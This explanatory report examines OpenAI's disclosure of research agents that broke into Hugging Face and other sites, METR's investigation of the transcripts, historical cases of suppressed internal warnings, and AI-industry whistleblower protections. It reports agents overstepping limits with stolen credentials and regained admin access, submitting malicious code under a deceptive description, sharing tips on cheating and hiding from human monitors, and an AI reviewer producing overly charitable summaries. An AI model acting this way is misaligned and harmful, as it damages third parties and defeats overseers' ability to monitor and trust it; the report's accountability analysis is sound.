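This is probably the most important part of the story for anyone judging OpenAI as a company, and it rests largely on OpenAI's own account. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but OpenAI had hired it to help the company's lawyers. The admissions are believable because they make OpenAI look bad. But readers can't tell whether there were other warnings, or who decided that the June test could continue.

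The full report also shows how a true statement can leave the wrong impression. On 28 July OpenAI said that no model planned for upcoming release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. Few readers would have guessed from that statement what OpenAI disclosed in August, that on 19 July agents running another internal model had regained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own systems. That model wasn't meant for release either, but it belonged to the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next product.

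No outside party has checked OpenAI's explanation of how training produced the behaviour, or its claim that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the attack. The investigators thought one of those safeguards would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but assessing this was outside their scope. Forlini points out that OpenAI didn't publish the exact prompt it gave the agents and that its technical report has no code snippets. The report does quote a note that one agent left in May, and the accompanying blog post quotes several messages from July.

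### Using AI to investigate AI

The investigators reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. A token is a piece of text, usually a little shorter than a word. Even if the transcripts averaged only one million tokens, reading them all would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work. The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading. The agents searched for particular kinds of behaviour, wrote summaries and picked out passages for people to check.

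Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators caught it making several errors. It left a large amount of data out of one early chart, and it reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

The model's judgement was also too charitable. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. The model's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second copy of the model to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. The investigators noticed no deliberate lying, but they say they might not have detected it.

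The broad findings are probably more reliable than the anecdotes. An error in a few transcripts would hardly change the estimate that about 700 agents took part, and the investigators could test some of their methods against known facts. But the finding that agents only rarely seemed motivated to hide from humans depends on the model recognising and reporting such cases, and a model that reads transcripts charitably is likely to miss them.

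The investigators would have benefited from more time. The analysis filled well over a thousand pages, and they say they could not read and use much of what three of their 12 searches produced. Repeating some of the work with another company's model would also have been useful, though OpenAI might have refused to let a competitor receive its transcripts.

### Was the investigation independent?

OpenAI called the investigation independent. Critics called that word misleading, because OpenAI had chosen the dates, could cut the text and would decide whether to invite the investigators back. They also objected that three people and six days were far too little for an incident of this size.

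The investigators defend their work partly on the grounds that they told readers about these limits. They also say OpenAI was forthcoming, kept providing data they asked for and brought them in while its own inquiry was still running. They call the exercise an "excellent precedent".

The investigators disclosed in a footnote that METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate the next incident. They write that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive claims. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

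A financial auditor who wrote this about a client would alarm its shareholders. METR deserves credit for admitting it, since readers would otherwise have had to guess, but they still can't tell which passages it affected. The motive wasn't purely selfish, because the public would know less if companies stopped letting investigators in. This is a good argument for making such investigations compulsory, since an investigator with a legal right of access wouldn't need to keep the company's goodwill or depend on individual employees there. OpenAI has fired the employee who was its contact with METR.

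The critics are right about the investigation's scope, which OpenAI largely controlled, but their case against the findings is weaker. The report includes much unflattering material about OpenAI's models, and OpenAI allowed its publication. However, none of the seven questions covered whether OpenAI's managers had made mistakes, so the investigation didn't show whether the company would have allowed criticism of them. If other developers treat the terms as a precedent, they may copy the restrictions as well as the access OpenAI gave the investigators.

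The investigation came closest to level 1 on Brundage and colleagues' scale, which grades audits by how little they rely on the company's word. The investigators saw unredacted transcripts and measured how complete they were, which is more than level 1 requires. But they examined one incident for six days, saw no records of management's decisions and spoke only to researchers. Investigators in a level 2 audit would have asked who saw the warnings in May and June and what they did about them. California's attorney general could obtain the records of management's decisions through a subpoena served in September.

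### The notices that followed

Twelve days after the two reports, other researchers revealed activity that the agreed scope had left out. Fortune (2026) reported that they had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on a German wiki, where the agents shared tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. Roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that someone at the company already knew about it.

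Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had traced agents to 12 more websites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. A footnote in METR's report had hinted at this, citing OpenAI researchers who said the models had tended to create improvised message boards since at least May. The investigators weren't allowed to pursue the wider pattern.

In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI explained why it had announced the Hugging Face break-in but not the wiki activity. It said it had historically treated misalignment as a research question, to be reported in publications such as system cards. It had handled Hugging Face as a security incident and disclosed it the next day. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI saw the wiki activity as more of the misalignment it had already documented. How OpenAI's staff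 classified an incident therefore helped determine how soon outsiders heard about it, although the classification probably matters little to the owner of a vandalised website.

OpenAI has since begun notifying affected organisations in stages, starting with cases in which its models may have bypassed security controls, disrupted a service or otherwise harmed a website. By late September it had notified dozens and published anonymised summaries, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). The summaries include "agent spam", OpenAI's term for unwanted posts by its models on other people's sites. On 25 September OpenAI added that research agents had sent training and evaluation data to outside services. It also disclosed that agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways, according to Global News' *OpenAI says its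 models engaged with US government websites* (2026).

OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) reports that the company was still searching roughly 50 petabytes of data. In July, OpenAI had described only "a small number of cases" in which models used exposed credentials, including four accounts connected with the Hugging Face attack. The later figure covers more kinds of activity, so the two aren't directly comparable, but a company's first count after an incident is best read as a minimum. OpenAI still describes the Hugging Face break-in as the most severe case it has found.

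The summaries don't name the affected organisations, so the public can't ask them whether OpenAI described their cases accurately. But the organisations can compare what OpenAI told them with their own records, and OpenAI can't redact what they publish.

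## Internal warnings that were suppressed and later came to light

Some of OpenAI's staff noticed its agents misbehaving weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the leaders who handled an outage that July didn't know about the agents' message board. Employees often see a danger before any auditor does, and sometimes they write it down. Four cases show what can happen next: the space shuttle Challenger, the tobacco industry, Facebook's research on teenagers, and OpenAI's decision not to tell the police about a user who later carried out a mass shooting. For each case, this section describes who knew what and when, which document recorded it, what stopped the warning, what the organisation told the public, and how the truth came out and how long that took.

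### Challenger's booster joints

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets, which Morton Thiokol built in segments for NASA. Two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal each joint.

Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had inspected the boosters from an unusually cold launch a year earlier and found that gas had blown past the first ring in two joints. He blamed the cold. In *Pre-Disaster Background*, he recounts that NASA managers insisted he soften this view for the higher review boards. In March 1985 Thiokol tested how quickly a squeezed ring springs back when the gap around it widens. At 100°F (38°C) the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F for more than ten minutes. The joints were known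 to leak within 0.6 seconds during ignition. Thiokol's engineering managers thought the results too sensitive to release, and NASA didn't see them until July.

On 31 July Boisjoly warned Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, that if a joint failed, the result would be "a catastrophe of the highest order--loss of human life". His warning, archived as *Memo from R. M. Boisjoly to R. K. Lund* (1985), is the best-known document in the case. Boisjoly's boss endorsed the memo but stamped it "COMPANY PRIVATE", so few people saw it.

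The memo led Thiokol to formally set up a team to fix the seals, but Boisjoly complained in October that the team couldn't get the staff or equipment it needed. At a conference that month, he also asked roughly 130 outside experts for help, but NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center had strictly instructed him not to tell them how urgent the problem was.

On 27 January 1986 forecasters predicted a temperature as low as 18°F overnight. Thiokol's engineers held a conference call with NASA that evening, and Lund presented their recommendation not to launch with the seals below 53°F, the lowest on any earlier flight. A flight at 75°F weakened their evidence, because gas had leaked on it too, though much less. Boisjoly couldn't quantify the danger when NASA asked him to.

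George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against it. Thiokol's managers then asked for five minutes to talk privately and talked for about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing until they could see that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager in the room, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Lund changed his mind. Only the four managers voted. Boisjoly points out in *Telecon Meeting* that NASA accepted the new recommendation without the kind of probing questions it had asked earlier.

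Lund later told the Presidential Commission that investigated the accident, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", whereas contractors normally had to prove that they were ready. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, observed that nobody could have met this reversed burden of proof. Five of the six joints held even on that freezing morning, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong.

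Thiokol's $800 million contract was also up for renewal that year, according to Michigan Public's *40 years after Challenger* (2026), and a delay caused by the boosters could cost the company $10 million. The Presidential Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself "to accommodate a major customer".

Stanley Reinartz, who managed Marshall's shuttle office, confirmed that he had decided not to pass the objections up the chain of command. Four senior officials, including the launch director, said they hadn't known about the objections, and the launch director said he wouldn't have launched if he had. When Reinartz asked at the end of the call whether anyone disagreed, nobody answered. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer who was in the room, told Michigan Public forty years later that he still regrets not saying, "There's a dissenting view here."

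At the first public hearing, on 6 February, a Marshall manager testified that Thiokol had recommended going ahead. That was Thiokol's final position, but he left out the engineers' objections. Four days later, in a closed session, another Marshall official said everyone had agreed that the temperature was no problem. Allan McDonald, the engineers' supervisor, interrupted from the back of the room to say that Thiokol had advised in writing against launching below 53°F. Thiokol had ordered its engineers not to talk publicly, but Boisjoly and a colleague, Bob Ebeling, anonymously described the call to NPR, which broadcast the story on 20 February, about three weeks after the accident. On 25 February Boisjoly made his memo public by reading it to the commission, less than seven months after he wrote it.

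### Was the danger hidden or accepted?

In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan says she began studying the disaster because it looked like a typical case of misconduct. She changed her mind after reading the records. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (Vaughan, 1998), which draws on more than 200,000 documents from NASA and its contractors, she concludes that the disaster came from "mistake, not misconduct".

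In Vaughan's account, engineers and managers came to accept the damage over several years. Each time a booster came back with a damaged seal, they first treated this as a new risk, then analysed it, found a local cause and declared it acceptable. Most flights had no such damage, so the problem seemed to come and go. Each decision made sense in light of the previous one, and the amount of damage they considered normal slowly grew. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. Others at NASA didn't intervene because they depended on the booster team's summaries. The shuttle had 60 million parts, and no senior official could study the evidence on each of them. She calls this structural secrecy, meaning that the organisation's size and division of labour kept people ignorant without anyone intending it.

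She also argues that the managers broke no rules by keeping the dispute at their own level. The testimony partly supports her. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, told the Presidential Commission that the launch rules set no temperature for the joints and that Thiokol had withdrawn its objection, so he had nothing to report. Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, replied in effect that critical problems had to come to him, and he could only conclude that Marshall hadn't considered this one critical. Both men could be right, because the rule let the people who had already accepted the risk decide whether it was serious enough to report.

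Vaughan's reading is less convincing about some earlier events. If Boisjoly's account is accurate, managers weakened a finding, withheld test results for about four months and told an engineer to hide the urgency of a problem from the experts he was asking for help. They may have believed the boosters were safe, but they were also controlling what other people could learn. The Presidential Commission also found that as the joint problems grew, NASA "minimized them in management briefings and reports".

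The remedy depends on which explanation is right, because punishing concealment won't help much if people have stopped seeing the danger. OpenAI's staff had seen its agents' message boards and let testing continue, which looks more like normalization than a cover-up. NASA changed its procedures after Challenger so that contractors' objections would reach the launch team. Seventeen years later, the shuttle Columbia was also lost, and investigators again blamed barriers that had "stifled professional differences of opinion".

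### Tobacco

On 17 July 1963 Addison Yeaman, the chief lawyer of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, wrote a memo about a forthcoming government report on smoking. In the excerpts in Frontline's *Addison Yeaman Memo*, he states that "nicotine is addictive" and concludes that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine".

Yeaman was more guarded about cancer. In the passage that Frontline reads as an admission that cigarettes cause lung cancer, he was listing what he assumed the government's committee would say. Elsewhere he wrote that the industry would hope to prove that nothing in smoke contributed to the disease, and that "the odds are greatly against success in that effort". He thought a link was probable, which is damaging in itself, but he didn't state it as a fact.

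Yeaman wanted the industry to stop repeating that the link was "not proven", pay for large-scale research and voluntarily put a warning on cigarette packets. His plan was partly a legal strategy, since smokers who had seen a warning would find it harder to win lawsuits, but it would also have told customers more than the industry did. The companies didn't follow his advice at the time.

In April 1994 the heads of the big tobacco companies testified to Congress. Brown & Williamson's Thomas Sandefur said, "I believe that nicotine is not addictive", and others said much the same, according to the transcript in Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco Under Oath*. One executive argued that cigarettes don't meet the classic definitions of addiction because they don't intoxicate people. Someone could sincerely hold that view, but it was awkward for Brown & Williamson, whose own chief lawyer had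 called nicotine addictive 31 years earlier. *Nicotine and addiction* (1995), a study of the company's papers in the medical journal JAMA, found that employees of Brown & Williamson and its parent, British American Tobacco, had investigated and discussed nicotine's effects on the body from 1962 to 1984.

The companies' lawyers helped keep such findings private. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) describes how they also helped choose which outside scientific projects the industry paid for. Lawyers in that role can steer a company away from studies likely to hurt it in court. If a study goes ahead anyway, the company can try to keep it confidential by claiming that it is legal advice.

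Brown & Williamson's internal papers became public because Merrell Williams, who worked for a law firm representing the company, copied them. Dick Scruggs, a lawyer suing the industry, and Mike Moore, Mississippi's attorney general, passed them to Congress. An anonymous sender called "Mr. Butts" delivered a set to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. Brown & Williamson went to court to get the papers back, but the university's library put them online. JAMA published several studies of them in July 1995, beginning with *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995).

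Jeffrey Wigand, Brown & Williamson's former head of research, had more difficulty making his account public. CBS interviewed him but withheld the interview in November 1995 because it feared the company would sue. *Conspiracy Theory Tobacco Litigation* (1997) records that CBS aired parts of it the following January, including Wigand's allegation that executives saw cigarettes as "a delivery device for nicotine". By then anyone could compare his words with the company's own papers. A memo by a company's own chief lawyer is harder to discredit than a former employee, whose motives and memory the company can attack.

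In August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the main American cigarette makers had violated racketeering laws and deceived the public for more than 50 years. She wrote that "they suppressed research, they destroyed documents", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. These findings are more credible because she also rejected one of the government's claims, finding no proof that the companies had deliberately chosen not to sell less hazardous cigarettes. She singled out the lawyers for their "absolutely central role", in a passage quoted by *In Tobacco Conspiracy, Lawyers Were Key* (2006).

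Kessler ordered the companies to keep publishing internal documents from smoking lawsuits for 15 years, as Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA* (2006) explains. She also ordered them to publish corrections, but their appeals delayed the advertisements carrying them until 2017 and 2018, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*. Signs with the corrections went up in about 200,000 shops in October 2023, 60 years after Yeaman's memo.

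### Facebook's research on teenagers

Facebook, now Meta, spent about three years studying how Instagram affected young people. In 2019 its researchers wrote on a slide, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." In 2020 they reported on an internal message board that 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that senior executives had reviewed the research.

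Facebook let its researchers warn their colleagues but kept their findings from outsiders. At a congressional hearing in March 2021, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said the research he had seen showed that connecting with people through social apps could benefit mental health. That August, two senators asked for the company's internal research on the subject, and Facebook replied without sending the studies.

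Frances Haugen, a product manager, had copied tens of thousands of pages from Facebook's internal network before leaving that spring. She gave them to Congress, the financial regulator and the *Journal*, which began publishing stories in September. On 5 October she testified to the Senate. The public learnt of the 2019 slide about two years after the researchers made it.

Facebook said the reporting had misrepresented its work, and some of its objections were valid. The "one in three" figure applied only to girls who already had body-image problems. One study had only 40 participants. In a larger survey about 12 issues, such as loneliness and anxiety, girls who struggled with an issue were more likely to say that Instagram helped than that it hurt, except with body image. Teenagers' opinions about what makes them unhappy are also weak evidence of what actually does. But Facebook published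 the slides, with notes on their limits, only after the leak. If it had published them earlier, outside scientists could have raised the same objections, and the company would have looked more trustworthy. Facebook also didn't explain in its reply why the senators hadn't received the research they asked for.

Later whistleblowers suggested that the problem went beyond one set of slides. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who had returned as a consultant, emailed Zuckerberg and other executives on the day Haugen testified. He cited a survey in which 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. He told the Senate in November 2023 that Meta hadn't acted on his warning. In September 2025 two former Meta researchers testified that the company's lawyers had interfered with research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta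 denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 related studies since 2022. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many proposals Meta rejected or changed.

Court filings that became public in November 2025 described an unpublished Meta experiment from 2020. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project and says the method was flawed, because people who expected to feel better without Facebook might have said they did. The objection is reasonable, although academic economists had found a small improvement in well-being in a similar experiment. According to the filings, one employee worried that keeping quiet would look like what tobacco companies had done.

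In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating the state's consumer protection law in a case about children's safety. The next day a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a lawsuit by a young woman who said their products had harmed her mental health. Meta said it would appeal. Unlike the leaks, the trials made executives answer questions under oath about their own documents and let Meta's lawyers put passages back into context.

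### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge attacker

In June 2025 OpenAI's abuse-detection systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees debated whether to tell the Canadian police, and some thought the messages pointed to real-world violence. OpenAI banned the account but didn't contact the police. In February 2026 Van Rootselaar carried out an attack in Tumbler Ridge that killed eight people and injured 27, according to The Standard.

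The Royal Canadian Mounted Police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack, according to MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). The public learnt of the staff debate from the *Wall Street Journal* later that month, about eight months after it took place. The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago* reports that OpenAI then confirmed it had considered alerting the police.

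No internal document from the debate seems to be public, so outsiders know much less about it than about the call before Challenger's launch. Even the published summaries differ on who decided not to alert the police. The Decoder reports that management did, while Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert police* (2026) implies that the dozen employees did so themselves. The case resembles Challenger if management overruled the staff. If the employees agreed after discussion, they made a judgement that turned out terribly, and "suppressed" is probably the wrong word.

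OpenAI said the account hadn't met its threshold for a referral, but reports of the threshold differ too. The Standard quotes it as a "credible or imminent plan" for serious physical harm, while The Decoder quotes it as a "credible and imminent risk". A credible threat that wasn't imminent could meet the first version but not the second. OpenAI might therefore have followed a strict rule or misjudged the case under a looser one.

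A company has good reasons to set a threshold for referring accounts to the police. Suppose that in a year it flags 10,000 accounts for violent talk, and five belong to people who will attack someone. Suppose its reviewers are very good, and refer four of those five but only 5% of the harmless users. The police would receive about 504 names, about 500 of them belonging to harmless users. Many would be novelists, gamers or people in distress, and some might be harmed by a police visit. But the police may know things the company doesn't, such as whether a person has weapons or a history of violence. That is an argument for referring more cases than the company's own evidence would justify.

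OpenAI has since accepted that its threshold for referring accounts was wrong. Ann O'Leary, one of its policy executives, wrote that the company "would refer the account banned in June 2025" if it found it today, according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*. In April 2026 chief executive Sam Altman apologised to the town. Outsiders still can't judge whether the new rule is better, because they don't know how many similar accounts OpenAI has banned without telling anyone, or what became of those users.

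### The misread Ford Pinto memo

A leaked document can also mislead people. In 1977 the magazine *Mother Jones* reported that Ford had known the fuel tank of its small car, the Pinto, could catch fire in a rear-end collision. The article made a Ford memo famous. In the memo, analysts compared the cost of a safety improvement, at $11 for each of 12.5 million vehicles, with the value of preventing deaths, injuries and burnt vehicles. They put the cost at about $137 million and the benefits at about $50 million, valuing each life at $200,000. Many readers concluded that Ford had calculated it was cheaper to let Pinto drivers burn than to fix the car.

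The law professor Gary Schwartz showed in 1991 that this was mostly wrong. Ford had written the memo in 1973 for the federal agency that regulates car safety, as an argument against a proposed rule. It concerned fires after cars roll over, not rear-end collisions, and covered all American cars and light trucks. Ford took the value of a life from the agency's own figures. The Pinto had been on sale for about three years when Ford wrote the memo, so the memo can't have guided its design.

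This doesn't clear Ford. In a lawsuit over a fatal Pinto fire, a California court upheld punitive damages on other evidence, including evidence that crash tests had shown the weakness of the fuel system before the car went on sale and that Ford had put off cheap improvements. The memo became famous because its short calculation seemed to reveal a motive.

Before relying on a leaked paper, a reader should find out who wrote it, for whom, and what decision it could have influenced. By these criteria, Boisjoly's memo is strong evidence, because an engineer working on the seals sent it to the executive who would later change his vote. Yeaman's is strong evidence about nicotine but weaker evidence about cancer. Readers of Facebook's slide needed context that the company supplied too late.

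### How warnings stop, and how they surface

| | Challenger | Tobacco | Facebook | Tumbler Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main internal record | Boisjoly's memo, July 1985 | Yeaman's memo, July 1963 | Research slides, 2019 and 2020 | Staff debate, June 2025 |
| What stopped the warning | Managers overruled the engineers and didn't tell their superiors | Companies ignored Yeaman's advice; lawyers helped to control research | The company kept its findings from outsiders | Staff or managers applied a threshold |
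| What the public heard | Thiokol had recommended the launch | Nicotine isn't addictive | Social apps can benefit mental health | Nothing until after the attack |
| How it came out | Official inquiry, an engineer's interruption, anonymous interviews | Copied papers, a former executive, lawsuits | Copied documents, then testimony and trials | Press report |
| Time until the public knew | Under seven months | About 31 years | About two years | About eight months |

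Managers heard the warning in each of these cases. Thiokol's managers listened to their engineers for hours, and OpenAI's staff discussed the account at length. Managers usually didn't act because the warning fell short of the proof they required, such as evidence that the seals would certainly fail or that an attack was imminent. A company that sets such a standard for itself can ignore a serious danger without breaking a rule. Even if it later describes its decision honestly, outsiders may still have no way to tell whether the standard was sensible.

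Some of the public accounts misled people through what they left out. Kessler found that the tobacco companies had lied, but the first Marshall witness accurately described Thiokol's final recommendation, and the claim that social apps help some people is probably true. A duty to disclose specific facts, such as whether any engineer had objected, would therefore have caught more of this than a law against false statements.

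The warnings came out fastest after Challenger because millions of people knew at once that something had gone wrong, and the president ordered an inquiry. Smoking killed far more people, but nobody could point to the cigarette that caused a particular cancer, so the industry could dispute the link for decades. The Boeing test pilot's ten-second reaction time became public only after two crashes led Congress to demand records. When a harm is gradual or hard to trace, outsiders depend much more on people willing to take documents without permission, as Williams and Haugen did.

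### The warnings nobody remembers

These cases are a biased sample because they became famous for warnings that seemed right. Suppose that engineers at various companies raise 1,000 serious warnings, managers overrule them all, and ten of the warnings are correct. After each of the ten resulting disasters, investigators find a memo that predicted it. Anyone who reads only about the disasters will think that engineers' warnings are always right and that managers are foolish to ignore them, because the 990 incorrect memos stay in the files.

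Some of these forgotten warnings preceded the Challenger accident. After one flight in 1985, NASA formally restricted further launches because of the seals, but Mulloy waived the restriction for six flights in a row before Challenger's last, and all six returned. On the morning of the accident, Ebeling and others expected an explosion at ignition. When the shuttle cleared the tower, Ebeling whispered to Boisjoly that they had dodged a bullet. If the joint had held for another minute, the July 1985 memo might now seem overcautious.

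Histories leave out warnings that organisations suppressed and that never came to light, which creates a bias in the opposite direction. The delays in the table are therefore probably shorter than is typical. Warnings that managers act on also tend to be missing, because nothing goes wrong and nobody investigates.

We therefore can't tell from these cases how often internal warnings are right, or how often companies suppress them. Estimating either would require a record of every serious objection staff raised, including those that proved mistaken. But managers don't need to know that a warning is right before they pass it on. Even if Thiokol's engineers had been only 10% likely to be right about the cold, the launch director would have wanted to know before sending seven people into space, and a day's delay would have been minor compared with the risk to their lives.

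## How AI employees can raise safety concerns, and what protects them

Suppose that a week before a release, an engineer at OpenAI finds evidence that the new model's safeguards don't work. She can tell her manager, go to the safety team, use a hotline, try to reach the board, write to a regulator or call a journalist. The later options involve people more independent of the company, but they generally carry more risk for her.

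| Step | Who decides | What she risks | Where the concern can die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | The manager, or the executive in charge of the product | A poor review, or a name for slowing launches | The manager doesn't pass it on |
| Safety team | Safety staff advise, management decides | Much the same | Management overrules the advice |
| Hotline | Compliance staff, with experts they consult | Colleagues guess who sent the report | Compliance finds that the right people have already decided |
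| Board | A committee of directors | Open conflict with executives | The report never reaches the directors, or arrives after the release |
| Regulator | Officials | Dismissal, perhaps followed by a long lawsuit | The company broke no law, or officials lack the expertise |
| Press | Editors | Dismissal, a lawsuit, lost shares | Journalists can't confirm it without documents |

Most concerns probably end at the first two steps. Many should, because colleagues who know the system can often fix the fault or show that there isn't one. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) recommends ordinary discussion for much the same reason. But the manager who hears the concern may also be responsible for the launch date. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from House Democrats about two OpenAI employees who warned executives, months before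 the attack on Hugging Face, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. According to the letter, which cites the *New York Times*, the executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If so, the warning reached people who could have acted on it, and a hotline leading back to the same executives wouldn't have helped.

OpenAI has run an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, since April 2024. Compliance staff read the reports and can pass them to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, reports in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that employees have no stated right to appeal or to write to the safety committee directly.

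An engineer who reports a concern through an anonymous hotline can still be identified by what she reports. If only four people saw the test results she describes, her manager can narrow the source to those four. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) prohibited staff from trying to identify anyone who used the hotline anonymously. The 2026 version leaves out that sentence and says instead that OpenAI can't access the data that would reveal a sender's identity. Even if that is true, the new statement doesn't prohibit a manager from guessing who sent a report.

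### What keeps people quiet

Confidentiality duties cover much of what an AI employee knows. OpenAI's list of misconduct includes leaking to the media, using unapproved communication channels, and taking documents out of its computer systems unless the law protects this. A company with valuable secrets needs rules like these. But an employee without documents may not be believed. Frances Haugen and Merrell Williams were both persuasive because they had copied documents.

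Employees also have reason to think that the company is looking for leakers. According to AIWI, anonymous sources told journalists in February 2026 that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, emails and documents, and used it to find out who could have leaked information. Huo (2026) reports in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* that OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October. The researchers say the company punished them for being outspoken, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information.

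Raising a concern can also put an employee's pay at risk. AI companies pay staff partly in shares that vest, meaning employees earn them gradually by staying. Someone with $3 million of shares vesting evenly over four years would give up $1.5 million by losing her job after two. She might also struggle to find similar work, because only a handful of companies train frontier models. In the San Francisco area, both partners in a couple often work in AI, and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that California's law doesn't protect a whistleblower's relatives from retaliation.

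### OpenAI's exit agreements

According to The Information, until 2024 OpenAI also required departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement to keep their vested equity (shares they had already earned). The agreement barred them for life from criticising the company.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, refused to sign. He could have lost his shares, which were worth roughly $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth. He described his decision on the online forum LessWrong, and in May 2024 the news site Vox reported on the agreements. OpenAI said it would remove some of the more onerous terms, and it has since dropped the policy.

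The agreements had been hard to discover, since a former employee who complained about one in public would probably have broken it. A LessWrong post that AIWI cites claims that the agreements had bound more than 500 people, only five of whom were publicly known to have been released. OpenAI may have released many others who never mentioned it. Still, the silence of OpenAI's former staff was a poor reason for confidence in the company, because they could have lost a lot of money by speaking.

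Whistleblowers then complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements were illegally restrictive. Senator Chuck Grassley took up the complaint that August in a letter to Sam Altman, writing that he feared the agreements were stifling reports to regulators (Grassley, 2024). One whistleblower said the contracts told employees not to talk to federal regulators, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. OpenAI answered that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, which are reports that the law forbids an employer to punish. A ban on talking to regulators would be more serious than a ban on public criticism, because regulators can investigate a company in ways that the public can't.

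### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by taking away vested shares.
2. To give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
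3. To support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

Six of the 13 signed anonymously. Of the seven who gave their names, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind still worked for one of the two companies.

OpenAI replied that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial" and pointed to its hotline and the board's safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the signatories' case thin. It noted that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the *New York Times* was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time, but allowed that the agreements might explain the lack of detail. Readers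 therefore can't easily tell whether a vague warning comes from someone with no evidence or from someone who isn't allowed to share it.

The fourth demand is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would presumably judge whether the other channels had failed. An employee who had only lost an argument might feel that the channels had failed, so the demand would need an outside test of failure, such as the company missing a deadline.

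### OpenAI's policy, clause by clause

OpenAI first published a whistleblowing policy in October 2024. It was three pages long, and the version of January 2026 has 13.

OpenAI's policy covers everyone who works for the company, including interns and contractors. It separates misconduct, which mostly means breaking a law or a company rule, from "AI safety concerns", which include any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. This category is much broader than the catastrophic risks in SB 53. An employee needs only a reasonable belief that the concern deserves more attention.

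OpenAI forbids managers to retaliate against people who raise concerns, even in subtle ways such as isolating them. It makes an exception for "honest feedback or performance management". Some exception is necessary, because otherwise an underperforming employee could call the hotline to avoid being dismissed. But a manager who wanted revenge would probably present it as a performance review.

Under OpenAI's policy, staff may report concerns to a government authority at any time without telling the company first. The policy names several authorities, including Congress and California's attorney general. It gives staff no similar freedom to talk to journalists or outside researchers, except where European law grants it.

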